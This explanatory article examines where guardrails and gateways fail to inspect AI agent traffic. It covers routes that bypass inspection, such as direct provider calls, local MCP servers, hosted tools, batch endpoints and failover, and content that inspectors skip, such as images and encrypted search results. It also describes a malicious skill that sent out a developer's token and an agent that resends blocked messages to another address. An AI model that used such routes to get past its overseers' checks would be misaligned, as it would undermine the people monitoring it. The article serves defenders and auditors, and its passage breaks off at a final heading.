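# Inspection gaps in AI agent systems: protections that traffic never reaches, and content that inspectors do not read

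## What is inspected in an AI agent's traffic, and what are the two ways to miss it?

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop: the model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. Most of these actions are *tool calls*, in which the model specifies a function to run and its arguments, for instance a database lookup. The data returned to the model is the *tool result*. All of this travels as messages between separate programs, so an organisation can place a check between them. A *guardrail* is an automatic check on content that can allow, block, rewrite or only log a message. Organisations use guardrails to keep confidential data from leaving and to catch *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in a document or web page so that the model will follow them.

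A guardrail can misclassify content it inspects, and developers measure how often it does. It can also fail to inspect content at all, either because a message took a route on which the guardrail does not run, or because the guardrail read the text of a message and skipped the image beside it. Accuracy figures don't measure either of these failures, since testers compute them from samples that the guardrail did read.

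### One request, hop by hop

An employee in purchasing gives an agent a PDF invoice and types an instruction to check it against the supplier's record and email the accounts department. The agent runs on a company server, and an outside provider runs the model. The agent reaches the supplier records through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data on separate servers.

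1. **Prompt and file to the model.** The agent sends the provider a web request with the instruction, the PDF and a list of the tools on offer. The PDF travels inside the request as base64, an encoding that turns binary data into ordinary letters and digits.
2. **Streamed tool call back.** The model answers with a call to the supplier lookup, and the provider sends this answer in *chunks* while the model is still writing. In Anthropic's streaming documentation of June 2026, the arguments of a tool call arrive as partial strings of JSON, a text format for structured data, which the receiving program joins up. In the worked example there, the words "San Francisco" span three fragments.
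3. **Call to the MCP server.** The agent, and not the model, contacts the server. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's revision of 28 July 2026, it sends a `tools/call` request with the name of the tool and the arguments.
4. **The result.** The server returns text (address, payment terms, open orders) and an image, which is a scan of the letter in which the supplier gave its bank account.
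5. **Second model request.** The agent sends the provider the instruction, the PDF, the tool call and now the result with its scan. It has to repeat everything because the model interface keeps no memory between requests: Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, as it stood in August 2026, tells developers to send the full history each time.
6. **The reply.** The model writes that the amounts agree but the account number on the invoice differs from the one in the letter. It adds a second tool call, to the mail tool, with a message for the accounts department. The agent carries that call out as in hop 3, and the loop goes round once more before the employee reads the final answer.

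The same content crosses several boundaries. The scan leaves the MCP server at hop 4 and goes to the provider at hop 5, and the PDF goes to the provider at hop 1 and again at hop 5. An inspector that misses something at one hop may therefore have another chance to catch it at a later hop, though sometimes only after the harm has occurred.

A message is also seldom a single piece of text. Anthropic's *Messages*, the reference page for the model interface in an edition that covers Claude Fable 5, defines a message's content as either a plain string or an array of blocks, each with its own type. The string is shorthand for an array with one text block. An inspector written only for the string form will work on every typed prompt but may miss an invoice that arrives in a block of another type. MCP results can likewise hold text, images, audio, links to further resources and embedded resources,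 with a separate field for structured data. A link holds only an address, so the material behind it arrives later, if the agent fetches it.

### The four usual inspection points

An *inspection point* is any place where a guardrail or the operator's own code reads traffic. Two of the four usual inspection points are *gateways*, servers through which an operator routes requests to authorise, log and inspect them. The third is the *hook*, a point in an agent framework (the library developers use to build the agent) where the operator's code runs. The fourth is the network proxy, which is older than agents and handles an organisation's web traffic in general.

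| Inspection point | Hops | Can read | Cannot read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | 1, 2, 5, 6 | Instruction, PDF, tool calls as the model wrote them, results that the agent forwards | The request that reaches the MCP server; results that the agent drops or shortens |
| Tool gateway | 3, 4 | Tool name, arguments, the result as the server sent it | The employee's instruction, the PDF, the final answer |
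| Framework hook | Between 2 and 3, and between 4 and 5 | The assembled tool call; the result, from a local or remote tool | Events for which the framework has no hook; what a tool does once it is running |
| Network proxy | Every hop that crosses the network | Destination and size; the body, if the proxy decrypts it and can parse the format | Exchanges inside one machine; bodies that stay encrypted |

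These are the most that each position allows. A product in that position may read a good deal less.

The model gateway has no part in hop 4, but because the history is repeated, the supplier's record passes through it at hop 5, before the model reads it. The gateway can catch an instruction planted in the record at that point, but the lookup has already run at hop 3. It could have blocked the tool call at hop 2. However, the agent program can add defaults or change arguments between hops 2 and 3, so the server may receive a different call from the one the gateway approved.

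For that reason, a tool gateway is attractive where tools can do damage. Kovrr's *Inside the Tool Call, and Who Can See It* (2026), a post by a vendor of AI governance software, rates it as the only position that can both read the arguments and prevent the action, but adds that it contributes nothing for tools that run on the agent's own machine. The first claim is too strong, because although a gateway has that advantage over instrumentation that only reports, a hook that runs before the tool call can also refuse the call. Yu (2026), in *Metis*, describes an agent runtime with this design, in which the agent's built-in tools, plugins and MCP tools all resolve through one registry before anything runs. Yu acknowledges that the runtime relies on each tool to declare its permission needs correctly and does not establish that a tool has no hidden side effects. If the supplier lookup forwards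 the query to a credit agency, a hook in the agent cannot see the forwarding.

The network proxy covers the most traffic but usually inspects it in the least detail. According to Kovrr, a conventional gateway of this type reads hostnames and paths, so it records a connection to a permitted provider but nothing about the request inside. The same July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes part of the request easier to inspect. Its *Overview* (2026) of transports provides for copying selected fields into the web request's headers, so that intermediaries can read them without parsing the body. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, a vendor's guide, gives an example with one header for the method and another for the tool name. A server's developer can also mark individual arguments for copying, but only if they are whole numbers, strings or true/false values. MCP advises against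 marking passwords, keys or personal data, because every intermediary can read the headers. A proxy that reads only headers therefore gets the arguments that matter least, and the specification still treats the body as the source of truth.

### Path gap, content gap and detection error

A *path gap* exists when a message reaches its recipient by a route where the configured protection does not run. A *content gap* exists when a message passes an inspection point, but the inspector does not read all of the content that the recipient receives. A *detection error* is a wrong verdict on content that the inspector did read.

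Suppose an outsider has put a false payment instruction in the supplier's record. If the agent contacts the MCP server directly while the operator believes all tool traffic goes through the tool gateway, that is a path gap. If the instruction is in the scan, and the gateway reads the result's text but forwards the scan unread, that is a content gap. If the gateway reads the instruction but classes it as ordinary business correspondence, that is a detector error.

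A perfect detector would eliminate the third case, detection errors, but path gaps and content gaps would remain. To tell a path gap from a content gap, the operator looks for evidence that the check ran on that particular message. The type of failure determines who needs to fix it and how. A path gap calls for a change in routing or configuration. A content gap calls for a better parser, or a rule that blocks what the inspector cannot parse. Only a detection error calls for a better model or better rules.

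The word "route" includes the path a message takes inside a product. If a message reaches the right gateway but passes through a part of the product where the operator's policy does not apply, that is also a path gap. The word "configured" excludes traffic that the operator knowingly left unchecked. That may be a poor decision about scope, but the operator knows the traffic is not inspected.

Both gaps are relative to one inspection point. The model gateway may properly read the scan at hop 5 that the tool gateway skipped at hop 4. In that case, the tool gateway has a content gap for that scan, but the deployment as a whole does not. The later check only helps if it comes before the event it should prevent. Suppose the mail tool sends the supplier's bank details to a stranger, and the only check that covers tool call arguments reads the history at the next model request. That check will report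 the leak accurately, but only after the mail has been sent.

### Two hard cases

Many guardrails have a log-only mode, in which they record a verdict and let the message through. If the tool gateway runs in this mode, it can read the supplier's record, correctly flag the false payment instruction and still pass it on. The operator then has inspection without enforcement. There is no path gap, content gap or detection error, because the gateway received the record, read it and judged it correctly. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, discusses this idea as "compromise recording", which means reliably recording that someone has gained access to the information instead of preventing it. They found it rare in computer systems, because it is hard to guarantee discovery once security has failed, when a clever attacker can undo the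 records.

The case changes if the operator configured blocking everywhere but one route applies the log-only setting. This counts as a path gap under the definition because the configured protection, blocking, does not run on that route, even though a guardrail does. An operator who asks only whether the check ran would miss this gap.

The other hard case is a check that reads only the first part of a long message. If the supplier's record is forty pages long and the guardrail reads ten but the model gets all forty, the remaining thirty are a content gap, even if the verdict on the first ten is sound. If the gateway cuts the record at page ten and forwards only that, there is no gap, because the model gets exactly what the inspector read, though the agent may do its job worse. If the detector reads all forty pages and misses a sentence on page thirty-eight, that is a detection error. If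 the detector's own software trims its input to fit a limit without reporting it, the result is a content gap that looks like a detection error from outside, so an operator can't classify it without knowing where the trimming happens.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

In computer security, the underlying requirement is called *complete mediation*, a term much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder list it among their eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They call it the primary underpinning of a protection system, and say the checks must hold during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They advise designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. This warning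 applies to hop 5, where the agent sends the whole history again. A guardrail that skips the older messages because it has already checked them relies on a remembered result and assumes that nobody has altered the history since. Anthropic's primer mentions that earlier turns need not come from the model, since developers may write them.

Three years earlier, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had set out what a mechanism must be like to deliver this. The report, for the United States Air Force, dealt with users of different clearance who shared one computer, any of whom might be malicious. Its central idea is the *reference monitor*, which compares every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that implement it:

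- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its checks are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs count as part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that the system always invokes it.

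The report applies these to a machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write files, however, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. The supervisor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, so it could not qualify as the checking mechanism itself. On tampering, Anderson notes only that several attempts to break into the system had succeeded. In present terms this was a path gap, because an ordinary, necessary operation went round a sound check.

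A path gap breaks complete mediation and the requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. Whether a content gap does too depends on what counts as an object. If the object is the whole message, the inspector was invoked and the rule holds. If the object is each part that the recipient can act on, the scan of the bank letter reached the model unchecked, and complete mediation failed. The second reading is more useful because the model acts on the account number in the scan however the scan was sent. But operators fall back on the first reading when they ask whether all traffic goes through the gateway, and they can truthfully answer yes even when there is a content gap.

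Neither gap, by definition, breaks the other two requirements, but both still matter here. Tampering can create a path gap, and a hook is the most exposed of the four inspection points because it runs inside the agent's own process. Size affects whether the operator can find the gaps. An inspector that has to parse PDFs, images and fragments of streams is not small, and if its detector is a language model, no test can cover all the inputs. Detection errors also belong under this requirement, because nobody can guarantee that a statistical detector "works correctly in all cases". The old model fits a gateway's authorisation work, where a list determines whether an agent may call a tool, better than it fits the judging of content.

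Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why such gaps stay hidden. Normal use does not exercise unwanted access paths, so they go unnoticed. A flaw in a mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse also tends to make it allow what it should refuse. A content guardrail usually works this way. It looks for bad content and passes the rest, so it treats an image it did not read the same as one it read and found clean. They recommend refusing by default, which for an agent would mean stopping whatever the inspector could not read.

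How far the 1975 principle extends to agents is still an open question. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, extends it from every access to every step of the agent's loop, with seven points of mediation between forming a plan and writing the audit record. Tallam gives a structural argument for full coverage but no formal proof, and leaves testing the whole system on a live agent benchmark to later work. Citing a study of the permission gate in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Yu observes that an agent can often get the same effect through different tools, which pass through different checks. Yu therefore makes a more modest demand than Tallam, that a gate must report which of those paths it covers.

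## How does agent traffic end up on a route with no inspector?

To put an application behind a model gateway, a developer usually changes two settings: the address the application sends its requests to and the key it presents there. The gateway keeps the provider's own key and forwards the requests it accepts. An application that nobody has changed keeps working, because it still sends its requests straight to the provider with a valid key. Those requests never appear in the gateway's logs, so the logs show no sign of a problem. People create such routes without any attack, in the course of ordinary work, for speed or convenience or because a default setting sends requests directly to the provider.

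### A direct call with its own key

Developers often create this route by following the provider's instructions. As of November 2026, the sample programs in Anthropic's *Web search tool* and in OpenAI's guide to web search create a client without specifying an address, so the library connects to its default, the provider's own server. A program copied from either page works immediately. Sending its traffic through the gateway takes an extra step that has no visible benefit for the developer. Applications older than the gateway also call the provider directly until someone changes them.

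The model gateway misses everything such an application sends. A tool gateway may still receive its tool calls, if the tools are remote and the agent reaches them through that gateway. Otherwise the best evidence is in network records. On an undated product page, Aviatrix, a cloud-networking vendor, advertises a service that finds workloads calling model providers by using flow logs (which machine connected to which address), DNS logs (which names the machines looked up) and the cloud account's inventory. These records can show that a call took place and where it went, but not what it contained. Finding the calls also requires a list of provider addresses, which Data443, a security vendor, advises re-checking every quarter because new providers keep appearing. The provider's usage records also help, but they cover only keys on the company's account, not a key that an employee pays for with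 a personal card.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports finding agents and other applications in its own systems that sent requests directly to providers such as OpenAI. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, explains that the company's teams monitor the agents they build for internal workflows with AI Guard, a Datadog product. They found the direct requests when they used its Discovery function to look for AI applications outside approved infrastructure. Levine and colleagues point out that an inventory based only on gateway traffic would have missed these applications.

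The post doesn't say how many applications or requests were affected, or which records Discovery works from. It is a vendor's account of its own systems, and it recommends the vendor's own remedy. It is still reasonable evidence that the route exists, since a monitoring company had reason to expect better of itself, but it can't support any estimate of how common the route is. Datadog's *AI Guard*, in its November 2026 edition, describes two ways to connect the product, through a library inside the agent or a plugin on a gateway. The plugin evaluates only the agents that route through that gateway, so AI Guard can have the same gap.

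### A tool server on the same machine

The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines a local transport called *stdio*. The agent program launches the tool server as a subprocess, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output. This exchange uses no network address or connection, so neither a tool gateway nor a network proxy can read the messages.

Usually, a developer with a task to finish sets up the uninspected route. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026) describes the typical case, in which a developer starts a local server to connect a coding assistant to a staging database or a production interface. The server works immediately, but the security team has no inventory of it, its credentials or the systems it can reach. Snowflake is promoting gateways, but its description fits the protocol's own advice. Model Context Protocol's *Transports*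 (2025), from the November 2025 revision, recommends that clients support stdio "whenever possible", and an earlier draft contained the same sentence.

Speed also favours the local route. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) measured a median delay of 0.01 milliseconds for a stdio exchange and 0.39 for a web request that stayed on the same machine. It calculated, without testing on a live network, medians of 30.4 milliseconds for a remote server in the same region and 62.4 for one behind a proxy. A model may take seconds to write its answer, so an extra 30 milliseconds adds little. The delay might matter for an agent that makes hundreds of small lookups, but for most developers the convenience of the local route probably matters more than its speed.

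If the framework has a hook for that kind of tool, the hook can still refuse the call. The model gateway still reads the result in the next model request. The target system, such as a database, also logs the query it received. Kovrr notes that this log is independent of the agent but does not show the chain of events that led to the query.

According to Kovrr, security software on the laptop may record that a new process started, but not which function the agent called or what the function returned.

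A hook also needs information on which to base its decision. MCP lets a server label each tool, for example as read-only or destructive, so an operator could write a rule that asks for approval only when a tool can change something. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 local servers chosen at random from the official registry and listed the tools of the 195 that ran. Of those 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no such label. For an unlabeled tool, the rule has to either assume the tool can change something or rely on its name and description.

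Tools built into an agent framework can also bypass inspection, even when no server is involved. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which documents the JavaScript version of the company's agent framework, the Agents SDK, stated in March 2026 that tool guardrails apply to functions the developer has defined, but not to the built-in tools that run shell commands, operate a computer or apply changes to files. An operator who attached guardrails to every custom tool would therefore still have none on the built-in shell tool.

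### Tools that the provider runs

A *hosted tool* runs on the model provider's servers. For example, a customer can list web search among the tools in a request. The provider then runs the search and gives the results to the model, which continues, possibly with more searches, before anything returns to the customer. Anthropic's *Server tools* calls this a server-side loop. If the tool in the first section's invoice example were hosted, the call to it and its result would no longer cross the company's network.

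Developers choose hosted tools because they don't have to run a server or sign a contract with a search company. Default settings also increase the use of these tools. In November 2026, Anthropic enabled web search for every organisation unless an administrator had switched it off. A developer still had to list the tool in an ordinary request, but in Managed Agents, where Anthropic also runs the agent, it was on by default. OpenAI's search tool, once listed, used the live web unless the developer restricted it to cached pages.

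The search does not pass through the tool gateway or the network proxy, and framework hooks often don't cover it either. OpenAI's tool guardrails, for example, exclude hosted tools. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* (September 2026) documents a third-party guard for the same framework that excludes hosted tools, MCP tools and agents used as tools. A companion guide, Arcjet's *How do I secure an OpenAI Agents SDK agent?*, adds that the framework reports when a tool starts and ends, but a guard cannot refuse the call at those points. That leaves the model gateway, and what it can read depends on what the provider returns. The first three rows below are based on the two providers' November 2026 documentation, and the last two are based on OpenAI's undated interface reference.

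| Hosted tool | In the response as standard | Only on request, or not readable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic web search | The query; each page's address, title and age; short quoted passages for citations | Page content arrives encrypted |
| Anthropic web fetch | The text of the page | |
| OpenAI web search | The action taken, usually with the query; the addresses cited in the answer | Every address consulted, on request; raw results, described only for images |
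| OpenAI file search | A record of the call | The search results, on request |
| OpenAI code interpreter | A record of the call | The output of the code, on request |

An operator who has not requested the optional fields therefore has less to inspect than the provider offers. Turning them on is a small fix, but it does not expose the text of web pages found by search. The readable passages in Anthropic's search results are short, limited to 150 characters each according to a September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Web search tool*. Google Cloud's documentation for Claude, as of May 2026, also describes the intermediate search results as encrypted.

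To continue the conversation, the customer must send the encrypted content back unchanged, and Anthropic decrypts it to restore the results to the model's context. If a gateway removes or alters the content, the request fails. The first turn has a path gap, because the page reached the model by a route with no customer inspector. When the customer sends the page back on the next turn, it does pass through the model gateway, but it is encrypted and the gateway can't read it, which makes it a content gap.

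A newer setting can remove even the addresses from the response. Since the February 2026 version of the search tool, Claude has been able to write and run code that filters search results before it reads them. The March 2026 version added a setting that drops these nested searches and their results from the response. The response includes them by default, and Anthropic offers the setting for workflows that do not need the raw content. A developer who uses it to tidy up responses may not realise that the gateway was relying on the dropped content.

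Even when a gateway can read the text of a fetched page, the model has usually read it first, along with any instruction planted in it. If Claude calls a hosted tool and one of the customer's own tools together, however, Anthropic holds the hosted call until the customer returns the other tool's result. A gateway could read the pending call during that pause and withhold the next request. Anthropic describes the pause as sequencing, not as a security control, and it does not occur when the model only runs a search.

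Some services run the whole agent loop on the provider's side. In an undated post, Datadog describes a managed agent on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, in which the customer's code runs only in the function that carries out an action. A guardrail in that function can check the action but does not have the full conversation. Datadog's comparison favours its own product, which places checks at several points in an agent that the customer runs.

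### Background jobs, retries and failover targets

Suppose the purchasing department wants routine invoices checked overnight, and someone writes a script with its own configuration file and service account. When the company later moves the daytime application to a gateway, the script keeps using its old address and bypasses the gateway. No employee watches the output, and the script may process more invoices in a night than the staff do in a week.

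There is little published evidence on this route. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), the notes to a December 2026 podcast, warns that a background task can call the model directly unless the operator denies direct calls, and recommends a test to prove that no such path exists. The notes give this as general advice and report no incident, but the mechanism is simple enough to make the warning believable.

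Providers' features for long jobs further complicate inspection. Hosted tools also work in Anthropic's batch processing, and Anthropic says the loop may run for more iterations per turn there than in an ordinary request. OpenAI's background mode, for research that takes minutes, lets a program submit a request and retrieve the final response later. If the program retrieves the response from a different address than the one it sent the request to, a gateway may inspect the request but never receive the response.

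Retries and failover can create an uninspected route that is open only part of the time. An engineer configures a second address so that the agent keeps working during an outage, and a popular model is available at several. Anthropic lists five platforms that run its search tool, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. If the second address bypasses the gateway, traffic skips the gateway whenever the gateway fails. Worse, the agent may treat a guardrail's refusal as an ordinary error and resend the blocked message to the second address. To fix this, the developer has to make the program distinguish a refusal from an outage, and the operator has to put the same protection on both addresses.

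The diverted requests never reach the gateway, so its log shows only a lull that looks like part of the outage. A hook inside the agent still runs because it does not depend on the destination. Flow logs record the unfamiliar address. Tests under normal conditions do not find the diversion because normal use does not exercise that path, as Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted.

### A second agent, or a coding assistant that nobody enrolled

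Developers often divide a job between agents. For example, one agent reads an employee's instruction, a second takes over the conversation and examines a supplier's record, and a third writes the reply. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* (November 2026 edition), input guardrails in the Agents SDK run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Neither kind therefore runs for the second agent, which reads the material most likely to contain a planted instruction.

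Tool guardrails don't fully make up for this, because each runs only on the function to which the developer attached it. They also don't run on the handoff itself, which looks like a function tool to the model but takes a separate path through the framework, according to the Japanese edition of OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026. The developer who added the second agent wanted a cleaner division of work and had no reason to think about guardrails. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect. Human approval covers more than the agent-level guardrails do. According to OpenAI, the run also pauses when a tool that needs approval sits behind a handoff or inside a nested agent. A model gateway can still read the second agent's requests if that agent uses the gateway's address.

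Coding assistants differ because the whole program comes from outside the company. A developer installs one and signs in with a personal or company account, and it connects to its vendor's servers. The model gateway never receives those requests, and the hooks in the company's own agents don't run in the assistant. The systems that the assistant touches record its activity under the developer's name. As Levine and colleagues note, a log may show that an engineer's token accessed customer data without indicating whether the engineer or an agent made the request. Cequence (2026), a vendor of an agent gateway, similarly says that an application firewall records unapproved agents' traffic only as allowed requests, because the agents log in with valid credentials.

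Protection for one kind of agent does not automatically extend to another. In November 2026, Datadog offered AI Guard for agents that customers build, but the version for coding agents was still in preview. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, applies automatic review to actions, but OpenAI warns that applications built on its API or Agents SDK don't inherit that review.

Enrolling a coding assistant in a model gateway would not cover everything it does, either. Levine and colleagues recount how Datadog's researchers found a malicious "skill", an add-on for Claude Code, and reproduced its behaviour in a controlled test. Commands in the skill obtained a developer's access token and sent it to an outside address while the assistant was still preparing the skill for the model. The model later refused to run the skill, but the token had already been sent. A model gateway would have missed this because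 the preparation stage runs before there is any request for it to inspect. A network proxy might have stopped the outgoing connection, and software on the laptop might have stopped the command.

### How common is bypassing?

No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much agent traffic, or MCP traffic in particular, bypasses gateways. The closest studies count clients, servers or reachable addresses.

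*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 341 MCP clients and found that 339 supported stdio, the local route. This count does not measure how often people use that route. Afsar counted what servers declared in the official registry. On 22 August 2026, 43.6% of the 24,135 servers were declared as local installation only and 49.7% as remote only, compared with 50.4% and 42.6% five weeks earlier.

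The 43.6% is not a bypass rate, because one heavily used server can carry more traffic than a thousand that nobody installs. Many of the local servers also don't run. In Afsar's sample, 37.5% of them failed to start and a further 13.3% needed credentials that the test did not supply. The remote share doesn't measure inspection either, because an agent can contact a remote server directly. If the movement towards remote servers continues, more tool traffic will cross a network where a gateway could be placed, though Afsar declines to infer a trend from two snapshots.

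Internet scans can't show how much agent traffic bypasses inspection. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP servers reachable over the web in May 2026, but it excludes stdio servers because they are local processes by design. Snowflake, drawing on August 2026 earnings calls, reports that MCP tool calls had risen 22-fold at Datadog since the last quarter of 2025 and 400% at Atlassian in one quarter. Neither figure shows how many of those calls went through a customer's gateway.

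The bypass rate is hard to calculate because a gateway logs only the traffic that reaches it. A researcher would also need records of the other traffic from laptops, cloud accounts, providers and the systems that the tools reach, and would need them from enough companies to generalise. Even within one company, these records may not match up. In Kovrr's example, records of the same event identify it by account at the provider, by session at the gateway and by process on the laptop, with no shared identifier unless someone arranged one in advance.

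## Why can a configured policy fail to run on traffic that reaches the product?

Routing all of an agent's traffic through a gateway guarantees only that the gateway receives it. The gateway must then choose a policy for each request. It may choose the wrong one, be unable to check that kind of request, or run the check and not act on the result. These failures are also path gaps, and they are harder to notice than a direct call to the provider because the requests appear in the gateway's log with the others.

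### Two policies for the same request

Two teams often configure the same traffic. A security team writes a policy for the whole company, and an application team adjusts the connection to one model. The product needs a rule for combining the two configurations. Agentgateway, an open-source gateway hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, changed its rule in version 1.5.

In agentgateway, a *backend* is a destination such as a provider's model. An operator can set an AI policy on the backend or write a separate policy and attach it. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, if the backend policy set even one field, the gateway used to drop the entire attached policy, including its prompt guards, which are guardrails on model requests. Since version 1.5, the gateway merges the two policies field by field and uses the backend's value where both set the same field.

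Suppose the security team attaches a policy that rejects prompts containing bank account numbers, adds a confidentiality notice to each prompt, and limits replies to 1,000 tokens (word fragments). The application team wants longer replies and a short name for its model, so it sets the token limit and model name on the backend.

| Field | Attached policy | Backend policy | In force before 1.5 | In force from 1.5 |
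|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt guard | Reject account numbers | Not set | None | Reject account numbers |
| Prompt enrichment | Add confidentiality notice | Not set | None | Add confidentiality notice |
| Default reply limit | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Model alias | Not set | "invoice-model" | "invoice-model" | "invoice-model" |

So before version 1.5, the application team switched off the account-number check by giving a model a nickname, without anyone editing the check itself. The security team could still open its policy, find the prompt guard there and confirm that the policy was attached to the right place.

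A prompt guard that has been idle for months may start rejecting requests on the day of the upgrade that fixes this problem. agentgateway advises operators to review every backend that has both kinds of policy and to remove from the attached policy any field that the backend should not inherit. If that policy also covers other backends, removing the prompt guard for one application would remove it for all of them.

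Merging also does not let the security team set a minimum that nobody can override. If the application team adds its own prompt guard, for example against abusive language, both policies set that field and the backend's value takes precedence. Read literally, the rule then removes the check for account numbers again.

In LiteLLM, another open-source model gateway, a defined guardrail runs on every request only if the operator turns on the `default_on` option. Fiddler, a vendor whose guardrail plugs into LiteLLM, warns that the gateway treats a missing `default_on` as false. The guardrail then runs only when something else selects it, such as the request itself or the settings of an access key. With the option on, the guardrail runs even if a request names a different guardrail or sends an empty list, according to LiteLLM's documentation of November 2026. The operator can still restrict the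 guardrail to streamed or to unstreamed requests, in which case it does not scan the other kind.

Someone selecting a guardrail by name can also mistype it. Since version 1.111.0, LiteLLM has rejected names that match no existing guardrail when saving an edit. But it checks only the names the edit adds, so a key can keep the name of a deleted guardrail.

A product may also accept a setting without applying it. Before version 1.5, agentgateway accepted a connection timeout set on a backend but ignored it. Version 1.5 also began to report policies that refer to nonexistent parts of the configuration. A timeout is a minor setting, but the example shows that an operator can't take the absence of an error message as proof that a policy is in force.

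### Endpoints without guardrails

Model providers offer separate web addresses, or *endpoints*, for jobs such as chatting, uploading a file or transcribing speech. A gateway can forward requests to an endpoint without being able to check them. Portkey, a commercial model gateway now called Prisma AIRS AI Gateway, lists endpoints on which its guardrails do not run. The list below follows Portkey's documentation of 28 October 2026.

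| Endpoint | What can pass unchecked |
|---|---|
| Files | Documents that a program uploads |
| Batches | Jobs made up of many model requests |
| Audio | Recordings, transcripts, text for the model to speak |
| Images | The description of the wanted picture, and the picture |
| Fine-tuning | Jobs that train a model further on the customer's data |
| Assistants | Whole conversations through OpenAI's older agent interface |
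| Retrieval of an earlier response | The model's reply |

The full list also includes some endpoints where little is at stake, such as the one that returns the names of available models.

Batch jobs may matter most for agents. A batch job usually takes its requests from a file that the program uploaded earlier, so a thousand prompts can go to the provider through two endpoints, neither of which has a guardrail. If the owner of the overnight invoice script from the previous section moves it to the gateway and later switches it to batch processing to save money, the script still uses the gateway's address and key, but the guardrails stop running.

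Portkey runs guardrails when a program creates a response, but not when it fetches one. In background jobs like those in the previous section, the program fetches the finished text in a separate request, so the text arrives without an output check even though both requests went through the gateway.

Portkey says its guardrails run only where it can extract text from the input or output. That is a good reason to exclude sound recordings, but a weaker one to exclude image generation, where the request contains a written description, or assistants, whose conversations are mostly text. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, which documents an interface for connecting an outside guardrail, lists image generation, transcription and speech among the endpoints it covers, but not files or batches.

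LiteLLM makes an exception for *pass-through* endpoints, where the gateway forwards a request to the provider without translating it. As of December 2025, LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* states that guardrails are off on these endpoints unless the operator turns them on for that endpoint. An unofficial Chinese translation, *Pass-Through 端點上的防護欄*, still gave the same rule in July 2026. The exception covers guardrails set for the whole organisation, a team or a key. Once the operator names any guardrail on the endpoint, all of those run there too.

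This default can mislead operators who use pass-through to move existing applications to the gateway. LiteLLM's *Why Pass-Through Endpoints?* recommends it for this purpose because the developer only has to change the address to get cost tracking, logging and budgets. After the migration, an operator will see the application's requests and spending on the dashboard, and could easily conclude that the company's guardrails cover the application too.

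Portkey exempts more than LiteLLM, but an operator can read its list of exemptions in a minute and then block the endpoints that nobody needs. LiteLLM's gap is easier to overlook and easier to close, since it takes one setting per endpoint.

Whether an exempt endpoint matters also depends on what the guardrail is for. In agentgateway 1.5, guardrails run when a program using Google's Gemini format requests a reply, but not when it requests a token count for a prompt. This gap is harmless for prompt injection, because the model writes nothing and calls no tool during a count, but it can expose confidential data, because the program has to send the prompt to have it counted.

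The makers document these limits, but an endpoint can also lack a check by mistake. GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (May 2026), an entry in its vulnerability database, describes an MCP gateway endpoint in the product Obot that did not enforce the access rules administrators had configured. Logged-in users could reach tool servers that the rules denied them.

### One route's policy on another route's connection

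MCP versions before July 2026 let a client and a tool server continue a *session* over many requests, and a gateway between them has to track which connection belongs to which session. A gateway may also have several routes with different rules. In agentgateway, for example, an operator can set rules for each route or backend on who may call which tool. The rules for a route to payroll records might block almost everyone, while those for a route to a public product catalogue allow every call.

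*Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes a defect in agentgateway versions before 1.4.0. The gateway took the authorisation policy from the current request's route and the connection from the session, without checking that both belonged to the same backend. It could therefore apply a permissive route's rules to a tool call that it sent to a sensitive server. The defect affected deployments that used MCP sessions and had several backends on different routes. The project published it as advisory GHSA-mvgg-jvj2-4frq, with a CVSS severity score of 8.1 out of 10.

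Version 1.4.0 stores the backend's identity with each session. Before resuming a session, the gateway compares that identity with that of the backend chosen for the current request and rejects the request if they differ. The developers also added a regression test for this case.

Guan found the defect and a member of the agentgateway team confirmed it, so the account is well supported. The defect resembles a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted, in which a system relies on something remembered from an earlier access. An operator who checked only whether an authorisation policy had run on the tool call would have missed the gap, because one had. To find it, the operator would need a log that recorded both which policy ran and which server received the call.

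The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 removes protocol sessions, so a gateway that handles only the new version has no session to match with a backend. Guan points out that older clients still need the session check, and agentgateway 1.4.0 supports both versions.

### A run through three agents

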